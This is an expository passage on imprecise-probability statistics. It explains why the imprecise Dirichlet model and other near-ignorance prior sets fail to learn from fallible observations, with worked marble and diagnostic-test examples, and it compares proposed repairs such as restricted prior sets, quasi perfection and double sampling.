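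A colour that has never been drawn keeps a lower probability of 0, however many draws are made. After 100 draws without purple, with s = 2, its probability lies between 0 and about 0.02. A person with these beliefs would pay nothing for a bet on purple. The symmetry and embedding principles require a lower probability of 0 for every unseen colour, as they did for all colours before the first draw. Haldane's prior treats purple as impossible, but the imprecise Dirichlet model does not, because its upper probability is positive. A lower probability of 0 is too low for someone who has reason to think the bag contains purple, but the model was never meant to represent that information.

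*A New Method for Multinomial Inference using Dempster-Shafer Theory* raises a different problem. Every Dirichlet prior spreads its probability smoothly over the chances, so an exact hypothesis, such as that a coin is perfectly fair, has lower and upper probabilities of 0. The IDM therefore rules out a perfectly fair coin, whatever the evidence. The Dempster-Shafer method instead leaves some probability uncommitted between the hypothesis and its negation. The IDM's prior upper probability for the range from 0.49 to 0.51 was also only 0.02, so a defender of the IDM cannot restore ignorance about fairness by replying that a physical coin is never exactly fair and that one should ask about a small range around 1/2.

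### A rival that uses no prior

Coolen and Augustin reject the idea that grouping should make no difference. They propose nonparametric predictive inference, which makes an assumption directly about the next observation and uses no prior over the chances. It builds on a proposal by the statistician Bruce Hill for numerical data. The n numbers already observed divide the line into n + 1 gaps, and Hill assumed that the next number is equally likely to fall into each.

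Colours have no natural order, so Coolen and Augustin replace the line with a wheel. The wheel is a spinner with one segment for each colour, and the sizes and order of the segments are unknown. Each draw is a spin, recorded as a radius where the pointer stops. After n spins the radii cut the wheel into n slices, and the method assumes the next spin lands in each slice with probability 1/n.

Each colour has only one segment, so lines of the same colour lie next to each other, and a slice between two blue lines must be entirely blue. A slice between a blue line and a green line could be blue or green, or some or all of it could be a colour that nobody has seen. The lower probability of a colour is the proportion of slices that must be that colour, and the upper probability is the proportion that could be.

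For Walley's sample, the wheel has three blue lines, two green lines and one red line. Two slices must be blue and one must be green, while the other three lie between lines of different colours. No slice has to be red, but the two on either side of the red line could be. The probability of red is therefore between 0 and 2/6.

| Next marble | IDM, s = 2 | Nonparametric predictive inference |
|---|---|---|
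| Blue (seen three times) | 3/8 to 5/8 | 2/6 to 4/6 |
| Green (seen twice) | 2/8 to 4/8 | 1/6 to 3/6 |
| Red (seen once) | 1/8 to 3/8 | 0 to 2/6 |
| Purple (not seen) | 0 to 2/8 | 0 to 1/6 |
| Any colour not seen | 0 to 2/8 | 0 to 3/6 |

Purple has only one segment, so it can fill only one of the border slices, but various new colours could fill all three. The number of colours seen so far now matters too. After ten marbles of the same colour, the upper probability of a new colour is 1/10, and after ten marbles of different colours it is 1. Critics of the IDM had asked for these distinctions.

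The method is also more cautious than the IDM at the start. A colour gets a positive lower probability only after it has appeared twice, so after the first marble, the interval for its colour is still 0 to 1. Coolen and Augustin hope that anyone who finds their bounds unintuitive will mostly find them too cautious. After a long run of one colour, however, their method is less cautious than the IDM. If all n marbles so far are red, its lower probability of another red is (n − 1)/n, compared with n/(n + 2) for the IDM with s = 2. The two are equal at n = 2, but after ten red marbles they are 0.90 and 0.83.

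Another of Walley's examples shows that grouping colours can affect the answer. Three draws give one yellow, one blue and one white marble, and we want the probability that the next will be red or yellow. The IDM with s = 2 gives 1/5 to 3/5 whichever list of categories is used. In nonparametric predictive inference, the interval depends on how the draws are recorded. If they are recorded only as "one red or yellow, two others", the interval is 0 to 2/3, because the slice between the two "other" lines cannot be red or yellow. If all three colours are recorded, the interval is 0 to 1, because the slice between the blue and white lines could be red and the two slices beside the yellow line could be yellow.

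Coolen and Augustin defend this by comparing a detailed record to a statistical model with many parameters, which can describe more but needs more data. Instead of Walley's invariance, they require that intervals from different records of the same data overlap, and that a finer record never gives a narrower interval. Single probabilities overlap only if they are equal, so for them the first requirement amounts to invariance. Coolen and Augustin consider invariance reasonable for single probabilities but too strict for intervals.

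The weakness of this defence is that a person who has the full record can always merge "blue" and "white" into "other", which narrows the interval from 0–1 to 0–2/3 even though it discards information. Coolen and Augustin answer that an inference from a coarse record should not be judged by details that the record has lost. That is reasonable for someone who only ever had the coarse record, but it gives no guidance to someone who has both, and Walley's problem began with a person who has to draw up the list.

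A method without a prior still needs assumptions. Coolen and Augustin stress that each colour must have a single segment, since otherwise a slice between two blue lines could contain anything and every interval would be vacuous. The IDM similarly assumes a limit on how often draws can differ. In each method, the person accepts the assumption without evidence and could not learn from repeated colours without it.

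Knowing how many colours exist can narrow the intervals from nonparametric predictive inference. Coolen and Augustin (2007), in *Multinomial nonparametric predictive inference with sub-categories*, give an example in which nine draws show four colours. If the number of possible colours is unknown, all four border slices could hold new ones, and the lower probability that the next marble has a familiar colour is 5/9. If only two other colours are possible, they can fill only two of the slices, and the lower probability rises to 7/9. The IDM with s = 2 gives 9/11 in both cases.

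Coolen and Augustin acknowledge that the IDM has some practical advantages over their own method. It can be used to draw inferences about the chances themselves, such as whether red makes up half the bag, and it can include prior judgements. Their method only makes predictions, and the 2005 version covers a single future draw. The two methods nearly agree when there is plenty of data and few colours, and in the limit both converge to the observed frequencies. Coolen and Augustin's method and the IDM's updating formula both assume that the observer can tell each marble's colour with certainty.

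## Why imperfect observations stop the model from learning

If observers can make mistakes, however rarely, the imprecise Dirichlet model stops learning. *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani, 2005) proved this by adding observation errors to Walley's model. Suppose a bag holds only red and blue marbles, and someone draws two and writes down "red" both times. With s = 2 and no possibility of error, the probability that the next marble is red lies between 1/2 and 1. If the person has even one chance in a billion of mistaking either colour for the other, the interval is 0 to 1, the same as before the first draw, and more draws do not narrow it.

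The result surprised the people who found it. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning under Prior Ignorance* (2006), Piatti recalls that it first appeared in computer simulations in July 2004 and that the proof followed over the next few months. In 2009 Piatti and colleagues showed that the problem affects every set of priors that expresses near-ignorance, not just Dirichlet priors.

### Latent and manifest variables

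A latent variable is a quantity of interest that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a patient has a disease. A manifest variable is an observable signal that depends on it, such as the result of a diagnostic test. Let θ be the unknown proportion of the population that is ill. Each patient is ill with probability θ, and the test result depends only on whether that patient is ill, so θ affects the results only through the patients' health.

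The emission matrix lists the probability of each signal for each latent category. It has a column for every category and a row for every signal, and each column sums to 1. A test that errs 1 per cent of the time in both directions has this matrix:

| Result | Patient is ill | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Negative | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Perfect observation corresponds to a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Walley's model assumes this matrix, though the assumption is left implicit in examples with marbles.

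Piatti and colleagues argue that nearly all data involve a latent variable. Even someone who looks straight at a marble gets only a reading of its colour, which could be wrong. Statisticians usually ignore rare errors of this kind, which is harmless with a single prior.

### What one negative result does

The effect of a tiny error rate is easiest to see with one test. With two categories, each Dirichlet prior in the model is a beta distribution over θ with total weight s and mean t. Let ε be the test's error rate in both directions, and suppose the first patient tests negative. Under one of these priors, the probability that the next patient is ill is

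[ε E(θ²) + (1 − ε) E(θ(1 − θ))] / [ε t + (1 − ε)(1 − t)].

The terms multiplied by ε cover the case where the first patient is ill but tested negative, and the other terms cover the case where the patient is healthy.

If ε is 0, only the second case remains. The expectation of θ(1 − θ) is st(1 − t)/(s + 1), and dividing it by the expectation of 1 − θ, which is 1 − t, leaves st/(s + 1). With s = 2 this never exceeds 2/3, however close t is to 1. Someone who began almost certain that everyone is ill must therefore change their mind substantially after observing one healthy person.

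If ε is positive, the terms that contain 1 − t vanish as t approaches 1. The numerator and denominator both approach ε, so the ratio approaches 1. A person who is almost certain that everyone is ill can now conclude that the test was wrong and keep their belief.

For any single prior, with t fixed, the answer moves smoothly towards the error-free answer as ε shrinks. But the credal set contains every t between 0 and 1, so for any positive ε it includes priors for which 1 − t is far smaller than ε. The upper probability is therefore 1 for every positive error rate and drops to 2/3 only when the rate is zero. Piatti and colleagues conclude that one should judge the size of an observation error relative to the weakness of the prior beliefs, not in absolute terms.

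### The general theorem

Theorem 2 of the 2009 paper extends this argument to any near-ignorance set of priors and any number of observations. Let f be a bounded continuous function of the chances, such as the chance of illness, and let L(θ) be the probability of the observed signals when the chances are θ. Suppose that before the data, the upper expectation of f equals the maximum of f. If L is positive wherever f reaches its maximum, and continuous nearby, then the data leave the upper expectation unchanged. The same holds for the lower expectation and the minimum of f.

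Corollary 3 combines the two halves. If L is continuous and positive everywhere, every function of the chances that had vacuous lower and upper expectations before the data still has them afterwards.

The proof of belief inertia for completely vacuous beliefs relied on point masses, and the IDM's densities are never point masses. But if the upper expectation of f is its maximum, the set must contain priors under which the expected value of f is arbitrarily close to that maximum. Such priors put almost all their weight on chances where f is close to its maximum. If the expected value is ε below the maximum, the weight on chances where f is more than δ below the maximum is at most ε/δ.

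Since L is positive and continuous at the maximum, it stays above some positive number c throughout a small enough region around it. Outside the region, L is at most 1 when the signals are discrete. If a prior gives the outside a total weight of η, the weight there after updating is at most

η / (c(1 − η)).

The number c depends on the data and the region but not on the prior, so we can choose a prior for which η is much smaller than c. For instance, if c is 10⁻²⁰ and η is 10⁻³⁰, the weight outside the region is still at most about 10⁻¹⁰ after updating. More observations usually make c smaller, but the set always contains priors with a smaller η.

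For events, the same conclusion follows from Gong and Meng's theorem about evidence with a positive lower probability. Any ten results from a test with a 1 per cent error rate have a probability of at least 10⁻²⁰ under every prior, so their lower probability is positive and the theorem applies.

The all-or-nothing bag is an example with very different priors. A single marble shows whether the bag is all red only if the person is certain to see its colour correctly. If they might misread it, the probability that the bag is all red never reaches 0 or 1, however many marbles they draw.

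The signals can also be continuous. Suppose a blood test returns a number that follows a normal distribution, with a higher mean for ill patients than for healthy ones. A very high reading is far more probable for an ill patient, but a normal density is never zero, so a healthy patient could have produced it too. The likelihood is positive everywhere, so the corollary applies.

The model also fails to learn when the error rate is unknown. In the 2005 paper, Piatti and colleagues let each observation have its own unknown error rate and described these rates by a continuous probability density, but the model still gave vacuous predictions. Predictions remain vacuous even for a person who is 99 per cent sure that a test is infallible, if the remaining 1 per cent allows for errors of both kinds, because the likelihood averaged over the two possibilities is still positive everywhere.

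Corollary 3 applies only to functions about which beliefs were vacuous at the start, so a person can still learn about other functions. With s = 2, the IDM initially gives a probability of at most 1/3 to the event that one of the next two patients is ill and the other healthy. Suppose the test with a 1 per cent error rate then gives five positive and five negative results. Under the prior with t = 1/2, the event now has a probability of about 0.46, so its upper probability has risen. Its lower probability is still 0, because other priors imply that half of the results are errors. The person now finds a mixed population more plausible but has learned nothing about whether the next patient is ill.

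### Which signals allow learning

For the IDM with a finite number of possible signals, Theorem 7 of the 2009 paper gives the exact conditions for learning about the next outcome:

- The upper probability of a category falls below 1 if and only if at least one of the observed signals was impossible for that category.
- The lower probability of a category rises above 0 if and only if at least one of the observed signals was possible for that category and for no other.

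If the emission matrix contains no zeros, neither condition can hold, and every category keeps a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1.

The possible chances for three colours form a triangle. At each corner, the whole bag has one colour, and on the opposite side that colour is absent. Priors that give red a mean close to 1 concentrate near the red corner. They can keep the upper probability of red at 1 unless the likelihood is zero at the corner itself. With perfect observation, one blue marble makes the likelihood zero there, because an all-red bag could not have produced it. Similarly, one red marble makes the likelihood zero along the whole side where red is absent, which raises the lower probability of red above 0.

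Even perfect observation does not remove every extreme prior. After we draw ten red marbles and no others, the likelihood is still positive at the point where red has chance 1, so the upper probability of red remains 1. The IDM's usual formula gives the same answer, since (10 + s)/(10 + s) is 1.

Some tests never give a positive result for a healthy patient but sometimes miss the disease. Suppose that one of ten patients tests positive on such a test. With s = 2, the lower probability that the next patient is ill is at least 1/12, because the patient who tested positive must be ill. But the upper probability remains 1, and would remain 1 even after a thousand negative results, because each could be a missed case.

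Piatti and colleagues derived a stricter requirement for signals that are category names, such as "red" for a red marble. If every category has some chance of being reported correctly, the model can give every category a positive lower probability only when errors are impossible.

Theorem 7 also allows a test with a third result, "inconclusive". If the positive and negative results are never wrong, one of each is enough to bring both ends of the interval for the probability of illness strictly between 0 and 1, even if most tests are inconclusive. Missing information therefore doesn't prevent learning the way possibly false information does.

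### Ten negative results

Suppose ten patients take the test with a 1 per cent error rate and all ten results are negative. With s = 2, a person who treats the results as infallible gives the next patient a probability of illness between 0 and 2/12, or about 0.17. If the person allows for errors, the interval is 0 to 1.

A formula in the proof of Theorem 7 can be used to calculate how extreme a prior must be to produce the upper figure, though neither paper does this. For each possible number j of ill patients among the ten, let wⱼ be the prior probability that exactly j are ill, multiplied by 0.01^j × 0.99^(10 − j), the probability of ten negative results in that case. The probability that the next patient is ill is then the average of (j + 2t)/12, weighted by the wⱼ.

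The table shows the results of this calculation. Its first column gives 1 − t, the prior probability that a patient is healthy.

| 1 − t | Probability that the next patient is ill |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.084 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.169 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.215 |
| 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.58 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.986 |
| 10⁻²⁵ | 0.99999986 |

Under the prior with 1 − t = 10⁻⁶, the initial odds are almost a million to one in favour of any given patient being ill. After the ten tests, the probability that the next patient is ill is 0.169, barely above the error-free upper limit. Under the prior with 1 − t = 10⁻²⁵, the same tests hardly change the initial probability.

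The difference depends on which of two unlikely explanations for the ten negative results is more probable. If 1 − t is small, the prior gives a probability of about (1 − t)/55 to all ten patients being healthy, and ten healthy patients all test negative with probability 0.90. The prior gives a probability close to 1 to all ten being ill, but the test would then have to fail ten times in a row, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. When 1 − t is 10⁻⁶, the joint probability of ten healthy patients and ten negative results is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, far higher than that of ten failures. When 1 − t is 10⁻²⁵, it is about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁷, and ten failures are more probable by a factor of about six million. The two explanations are equally probable when 1 − t is close to 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, so only priors with 1 − t below roughly 10⁻¹⁸ still favour all ten patients being ill.

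The problem does not show up with a single prior. The uniform prior, with t = 0.5, gives the next patient a probability of illness of 0.083 if the test is never wrong and 0.084 if it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, so anyone using that prior would reasonably ignore the errors.

Better evidence lowers the threshold for 1 − t, but never to zero. For a prior to withstand twenty negative results, 1 − t must be below about 2.5 × 10⁻³⁸. With ten results and an error rate of one in a million, it must be below about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵⁹. The IDM includes priors below any such threshold because t can be arbitrarily close to 1.

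The problem is just as hard to see in an example from the 2005 paper. The data consist of 35 observations, 12 of one category and 23 of the other, with an error rate of 20 per cent. When Piatti and colleagues plotted the probability of the less frequent category against its prior mean, the curve seemed to peak at about 0.34. They had to magnify the part where the prior mean is between 0.99999 and 1 to see the curve climb to 1.

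### Three attempts to avoid the result

A natural response is to start from the test results, which anyone can observe, and work back to the patients' health. Let ξ be the chance that a test comes out positive. If ε₁ is the rate of false positives and ε₂ the rate of false negatives, then

ξ = (1 − ε₂)θ + ε₁(1 − θ).

This chance must lie between ε₁ and 1 − ε₂, or between 0.01 and 0.99 for the test with 1 per cent errors. Piatti and colleagues examined three ways of using ξ to recover informative predictions and found that none works.

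The most careful way to predict test results is to convert each IDM prior over θ into the corresponding prior over ξ, the chance of a positive result. The converted priors are beta distributions rescaled to the range from ε₁ to 1 − ε₂. This range excludes 0 and 1, the only values of ξ at which a sequence of positive and negative results can have zero probability. The likelihood is therefore positive throughout the range and, as before, no amount of data removes the effect of the extreme priors. In the medical example, the probability that the next test is positive is bounded only by 0.01 and 0.99, both before the first result and after any number of results. A person who takes the error rates into account cannot learn to predict test results either, so setting aside the patients' true condition does not avoid the problem.

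One could instead apply the ordinary IDM to the test results, as though ξ could be anything from 0 to 1, and then use the error rates to convert its predictions into probabilities of illness. If the test has the same error rate ε in both directions, the conversion subtracts ε from each probability and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. After the ten negative results, the probability that the next test is positive lies between 0 and 2/12, which converts to a probability of illness between about −0.01 and 0.16.

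The conversion gives negative probabilities because the priors it starts from put weight on values of ξ below ε, which ξ can never take. Replacing the negative values with 0 does not solve the problem. In an example from the 2005 paper, the error rate is 20 per cent and all ten observations show the same category. The upper probability of the other category is (2/12 − 0.2)/0.6, or about −0.06. Replacing this with 0 would make the person certain about the next outcome after ten observations, even though each could be wrong.

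The remaining option is to leave out the latent variable, apply the IDM to the recorded data and treat its predictions as predictions about the quantity of interest. For the ten patients, this gives an interval of 0 to 0.17 for the probability of illness. The calculation is valid only if observation is perfect, an assumption that Piatti and colleagues consider false in most if not all real problems.

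The assumption can also lead to large mistakes. For a disease that affects one person in a thousand, the test with 1 per cent errors comes out positive for about 1.1 per cent of people tested, and most of these results are false alarms. With enough data, someone who treated the results as infallible would put the probability that the next patient is ill at about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the true figure.

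### Useful results from a false assumption

People who apply the IDM still normally treat the data as infallible. They have used the model to classify data, analyse tables of counts and study learning in games, among other things. Piatti and colleagues accept that several of these applications have produced useful results. They call the conflict between these results and their theorems a paradox and leave it as an open problem.

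The full result requires every category to have some chance of producing every signal. Marbles can meet this condition even if nobody could mistake a red one for a blue one, because someone can still write down the wrong word or copy the wrong line. Any positive probability of such a slip is enough, so a person who wanted to dissolve the paradox by denying that the theorems apply would have to rule out these slips too.

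A more promising explanation is that the IDM works in practice because it gives nearly the same answers as a model that allows for rare errors but leaves out the most extreme priors, which cause the trouble. Piatti had already suggested this in his thesis for the case of two categories. The ten negative results fit his suggestion. Among priors with 1 − t of at least 10⁻⁶, the highest probability of illness is 0.169 when errors are allowed for, compared with the IDM's upper limit of 0.167 when they are not.

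This explains the useful results, but it does not show that a person can learn from fallible data while nearly ignorant. Someone who leaves out the extreme priors starts with a positive lower probability for each category. By Walley's argument about longer and longer lists of colours, they then cannot satisfy both the symmetry and embedding principles.

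## Smaller prior sets that allow learning

The priors that stop the imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM) from learning are the ones closest to certainty, such as a prior under which a patient is healthy with probability 10⁻²⁵. At the end of their 2009 paper, Piatti and colleagues suggest excluding these priors. They propose defining a distance between priors and admitting only those that lie at least some fixed distance from every deterministic prior, which is one that assigns probability 1 to a single category for every patient. The fixed distance can be any positive number, however small. They mention preliminary experiments in which sets restricted in this way did allow learning.

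### How much evidence the restricted model needs

In the IDM, the simplest version of this repair keeps every component of the mean vector t between δ and 1 − δ, for some small positive δ. Suppose again that patients are either ill or healthy, that t is the prior mean of the proportion who are ill, and that a test gives the wrong result with probability ε for ill and healthy patients alike. Unlike the full IDM, the restricted model has a most extreme prior in each direction. Piatti proved in his thesis that, whatever the test results, the probability that the next patient is ill rises with t, so the lower probability comes from t = δ and the upper from t = 1 − δ. Each of these priors has full support and allows learning from fallible data, so the interval has to move.

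Piatti did not calculate how long this takes, but his formulas make it easy to do so. Suppose the first m patients all test positive. Under the prior with t = δ, there are two main explanations. One is that everybody is healthy and the test failed m times, which has a probability of about ε^m. The other is that all m patients are ill and the test was right each time. With s = 2, the prior probability that m patients are all ill is about 2δ/(m(m + 1)), so this explanation has a probability of about 2δ(1 − ε)^m/(m(m + 1)). The second explanation overtakes the first when

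m log((1 − ε)/ε) = log(1/δ) + log(m(m + 1)/2).

The last term grows slowly, so for small δ the number of contrary results needed is roughly

m ≈ log(1/δ) / log((1 − ε)/ε).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶ this gives 3.0, or about 3.5 with the last term included. The table shows the lower probability that the next patient is ill, calculated from Piatti's full formula with s = 2.

| Positive results in a row | Full IDM, test never wrong | ε = 0.01, δ = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 0.01, δ = 10⁻¹² |
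|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.085 | below 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.601 | below 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.710 | below 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.750 | 0.747 | 0.033 |
| 7 | 0.778 | 0.775 | 0.599 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.795 |

The lower probability stays near zero for the first few patients, then jumps almost to the value it would have if the test were infallible and remains close to that value.

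Three or four results are enough only when they all agree. If one patient in ten tests positive, the other nine results support the belief that nobody is ill, so the evidence against that belief builds up more slowly. The average evidence per patient, 0.1 log(0.1/0.01) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.99), or about 0.14, then replaces the denominator log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 4.6 for this test. It now takes about 95 patients to outweigh the prior with t = 10⁻⁶.

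### Is δ arbitrary?

Piatti and colleagues say the main problem with their proposal is justifying the restriction. Nothing in the patient's situation favors 10⁻⁶ over 10⁻⁹, and a person who knows nothing has no reason to choose either.

The choice of δ matters more when the data are poor. The delay depends on the logarithm of δ, so with a 1 per cent error rate, making δ a thousand times smaller adds only one and a half results to the number required. With an error rate of 20 per cent it adds five, and with 40 per cent it adds seventeen. Two people whose values of δ differ by several orders of magnitude will soon reach similar conclusions if they have a good test, but with a poor one they may disagree for the whole of a small study, and its conclusion will then depend partly on an arbitrary number. The IDM's other parameter, s, is arbitrary too, but Bernard could compare its values with the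 answers of established methods, and there is no comparable benchmark for δ.

In his thesis, Piatti tried to derive the restriction from an assumption that people could recognise that they hold, which he called quasi perfection. After seeing the test results, the person considers it at least K times as probable that the whole record is free of errors as that it contains any, for some K above 1. With two categories and a record that contains both, this holds only for priors whose mean t lies between two limits, which move towards 0 and 1 as ε shrinks.

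Piatti's example has ten observations, five of each category, with s = 2. With ε = 0.01 and K = 6.5, the assumption allows every t from 0.0000083 to 0.9999917. The lower and upper probabilities for the next observation differ by only about 0.009 from the ordinary IDM's 5/12 and 7/12. With ε = 0.05, the condition is much harder to meet. Even in the limiting case, K = 1, t can only range from 0.012 to 0.988, and above K = 1.174 no prior qualifies. Piatti also proved that for any record and any tolerance, there is an error rate below which the two models agree to within that tolerance. This result formalizes his explanation for the IDM's practical success.

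Quasi perfection is easier to interpret than a bare δ, but it makes the set of priors depend on the data. If all ten results are positive, the assumption removes only the priors with t close to 0, and if all ten are negative, only those with t close to 1. The person therefore chooses which opinions to exclude after seeing which ones the evidence contradicts, so the resulting set is hard to describe as a prior state of belief.

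The assumption also suits only small samples, as Piatti intended. With a 1 per cent error rate, the probability that a hundred results contain no error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Under any prior, the probability of no error that a person assigns after seeing the results also averages 0.37. Quasi perfection requires this probability to exceed one half, so it must fail for many possible sets of results. A fixed δ has neither of these problems.

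### What the restricted set no longer represents

Piatti and colleagues concede that a restricted set does not model ignorance. With δ = 10⁻⁶, a person would pay a ten-thousandth of a cent for a bet that pays one euro if the next marble is red. The sum is negligible, but Walley's argument about long lists applies to any positive lower probability. If the list has more than a million colours, they cannot all have a prior mean of at least 10⁻⁶, so the restricted set is empty.

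On shorter lists, the restricted model still treats all colours alike, so it satisfies the symmetry principle. It violates the embedding principle, because lower probabilities add up when colours merge. Red gets a lower probability of 10⁻⁶ from someone who lists "red" and "not red", but 10⁻⁴ from someone who splits red into a hundred shades. If the observer misreads red as not red, or the reverse, 1 per cent of the time, the delay formula gives three contrary marbles for the first person and two for the second. The arbitrary list of colours therefore affects the answer again, but only by about one marble, far less than under the uniform prior. This seems tolerable to someone who wants usable predictions, but not to someone who holds that the answer must not depend on the list at all.

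No choice of prior set avoids the trade-off. Mangili and Benavoli (2013), in *New Prior Near-ignorance Models on the Simplex*, note that near-ignorance is incompatible with Serafín Moral's strong learning principle, which requires learning under any probabilistic link between the chances and the data. Because of this incompatibility, Moral argued in *Imprecise probabilities for representing ignorance about a parameter* (2012) that even a person without information should start with intervals narrower than 0 to 1.

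In *Imprecise probability models for learning multinomial distributions from data*, Masegosa and Moral (2014) propose the imprecise sample size Dirichlet model, which keeps the prior means fixed and lets the total weight s vary over an interval. Suppose the means are all 1/k and s runs from 1 to 10. With the two categories "red" and "not red", the probability of red is exactly 1/2 before the first draw. After six draws with one red marble, it lies between 0.21 and 0.38. The probability is precise until there are data because s affects only how fast the model learns. No prior in the set is close to deterministic, so fallible observations cause no special difficulty. But the starting probability of 1/k depends on the list of categories, as it did for Laplace.

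### Replacing δ with evidence

Researchers can also rule out the extreme priors by checking some of the data. Omar and Augustin (2022) do this in *Imprecise Learning from Misclassified and Incomplete Categorical Data with Unknown Error Structure* for surveys and similar data with unknown error rates and some missing answers. They use double sampling, which means classifying a small subsample twice, once with the cheap but fallible method and once with an accurate one. They compare the two sets of classifications to estimate the error rates and to derive a Dirichlet prior for what they call quasi-near-ignorance. Updating this prior with the remaining data gives non-trivial estimates. Omar, von Oertzen and Augustin (2022) use a quasi-near-ignorant version of the IDM for errors and missing answers that do not occur at random.

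The ordinary IDM shows why an accurate subsample helps. Suppose doctors examine twenty patients thoroughly and find three of them ill. With s = 2, the probability that the next patient is ill now lies between 3/22 and 5/22. The extreme priors have become moderate, so thousands of results from the fallible test can narrow the interval further. The subsample has to contain both ill and healthy patients, though. If all twenty are healthy, the upper probability falls to 2/22, but the lower probability is still 0, and no number of positive results from the fallible test will raise it.

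Double sampling is less open to the charge of arbitrariness than quasi perfection, because the restriction on the prior set comes from observations that anyone can inspect. It doesn't show that a person can learn from fallible data alone. It also needs an accurate method of measurement, which may not exist for a latent variable such as a person's attitude or the state of an economy.

The difficulty that keeps vacuous beliefs about a coin from changing also arises when the unknown is which model to trust. The project description *Ignorance, caution and the naive credal classifier* deals with a classifier that uses sets of priors and is slow to recognise irrelevant features. It proposes averaging the predictions of many versions of the classifier, each using a different subset of the features. Preliminary research indicated that complete ignorance about which version deserves more credence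 made learning impossible, so the project set out to develop a weaker "quasi-ignorance". Giving each version a prior weight of at least 10⁻⁶ would be enough to restore learning. If one version then makes the data a billion times more probable than any other does, its posterior weight will be at least 0.999.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies sets of priors to the testing of language models. The prior for a model's success rates has its own parameters, and a further distribution describes uncertainty about those parameters. The paper represents ignorance as a set of admissible values for the parameters of this further distribution. Each value gives a posterior, and the lowest and highest of these form the bounds on reliability. The edge of the admissible set has the same role as δ. If graders sometimes mark answers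 wrongly, a set that reaches arbitrarily close to certainty would leave the bounds on the success rates at their starting values.

### Other near-ignorance models

Some statisticians keep near-ignorance and change the kind of prior instead. *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023), which covers neural networks with sets of priors, recommends being vacuous in the respects that matter most for the analysis. This is bad advice when the data are fallible, because under the conditions of Piatti and colleagues' general theorem, a person will learn nothing in those respects.

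Mangili and Benavoli looked for alternatives to the IDM that share its good properties. One can sample from a Dirichlet distribution by drawing a positive amount for each colour from a gamma distribution and dividing each amount by the total. They replaced the gamma distribution with other distributions. In one of their models, the probability of a colour seen aᵢ times in n draws lies between (aᵢ − s)/n and (aᵢ + s)/n, cut off at 0 and 1. For the three colours in Walley's sample, with s = 1, this gives the same intervals as Coolen and Augustin's method, which uses no prior.

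Another of their models addresses the complaint that the IDM's bounds ignore how many different colours have been seen. The upper probability of a colour is (aᵢ + m/2)/n, where m is the number of other colours seen. If purple is still unseen, its upper probability is 0.05 after ten marbles of one colour and 0.5 after ten marbles of ten different colours. The drawback is that posterior answers depend on how colours are grouped.

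These models are all vacuous about the chance of each colour, so none of them can learn about the next marble if an observer might mistake any colour for any other. Mangili and Benavoli acknowledge that their learning requirement is weaker than Moral's, because it assumes the observer sees each category directly.

### Measuring a quantity

Near-ignorance is more compatible with learning when the unknown is a number on an unbounded scale. Benavoli and Zaffalon developed sets of priors for exponential families, a large class of statistical models that includes the normal, Poisson and multinomial distributions. They require these sets to satisfy invariance and convergence as well as near-ignorance and learning. Invariance means that certain changes to the parameter, such as moving the zero of the scale, leave the set of priors unchanged. Convergence means that the set's influence on the conclusions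 vanishes as observations accumulate.

Suppose a surveyor wants the height difference μ between two points, and the readings are normally distributed around μ with a known standard deviation σ. The priors have densities proportional to e^(ℓμ) between −r and r, where ℓ ranges from −c to c and r grows without limit. As r grows, the prior's weight moves towards plus infinity if ℓ is positive and minus infinity if ℓ is negative, so the expected height difference is completely undetermined before any readings. Moving the zero of the scale multiplies each density by a constant, which makes no difference in the limit.

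The likelihood of n readings with average y is proportional to exp(−n(μ − y)²/(2σ²)). Multiplying it by e^(ℓμ) shifts its peak by ℓσ²/n and leaves its shape alone. The lower and upper expectations of μ after the readings are therefore

y − cσ²/n and y + cσ²/n.

All four requirements hold. If σ is 1 metre, c is 2 per metre and the first reading is 5 metres, the expected difference lies between 3 and 7 metres. After ten readings that average 5 metres, it lies between 4.8 and 5.2 metres.

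The set is still far from complete ignorance. In the limit, each of these priors gives probability zero to any bounded range, so before the first reading the surveyor is certain that the height difference is not between minus a million and plus a million metres. This is possible only because the limiting priors are finitely additive, meaning that the probabilities of infinitely many separate ranges need not add up to the probability of all those ranges combined.

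The surveyor learns even though every reading contains an error. The theorem of Piatti and colleagues does not apply, because the extreme priors concentrate on ever more distant values of μ, where the likelihood of the readings falls to zero. An additional latent variable need not change this. If the true difference varies from day to day and follows a normal distribution around μ with variance τ², the formula still holds with σ² + τ² in place of σ².

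Occasional gross errors do change it. Suppose one reading in a hundred has nothing to do with μ, perhaps because someone copied it from the wrong page, and could be any number. The observed readings could then all be such errors, however large μ is, so their likelihood no longer falls to zero as μ grows. The extreme priors keep all their weight at infinity, and the expected height difference is as undetermined after a thousand readings as it was before the first.

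Fixing r would restore learning, just as δ does for the IDM, but it would take more readings. If r is 1,000 metres and the gross errors are spread evenly from −r to r, the prior with ℓ = 2 favours heights near 1,000 metres over heights near 5 metres by a factor of about e¹⁹⁹⁰. Each ordinary reading near 5 metres reduces this by a factor of about e¹¹ on average, so the surveyor would need nearly two hundred readings to bring the upper expectation down from the top of the range.

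## Other ways of updating a set of priors

Most of the repairs so far narrow the set of priors. Another approach keeps the set as wide as possible and changes the updating rule. Element-wise updating conditions each prior separately, without comparing it with the others, so a prior that puts all its probability on a 0.001 chance of heads stays in the set after nine heads and one tail. A rule that discards priors that predicted the data badly would remove it.

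### Keeping the priors that predicted well

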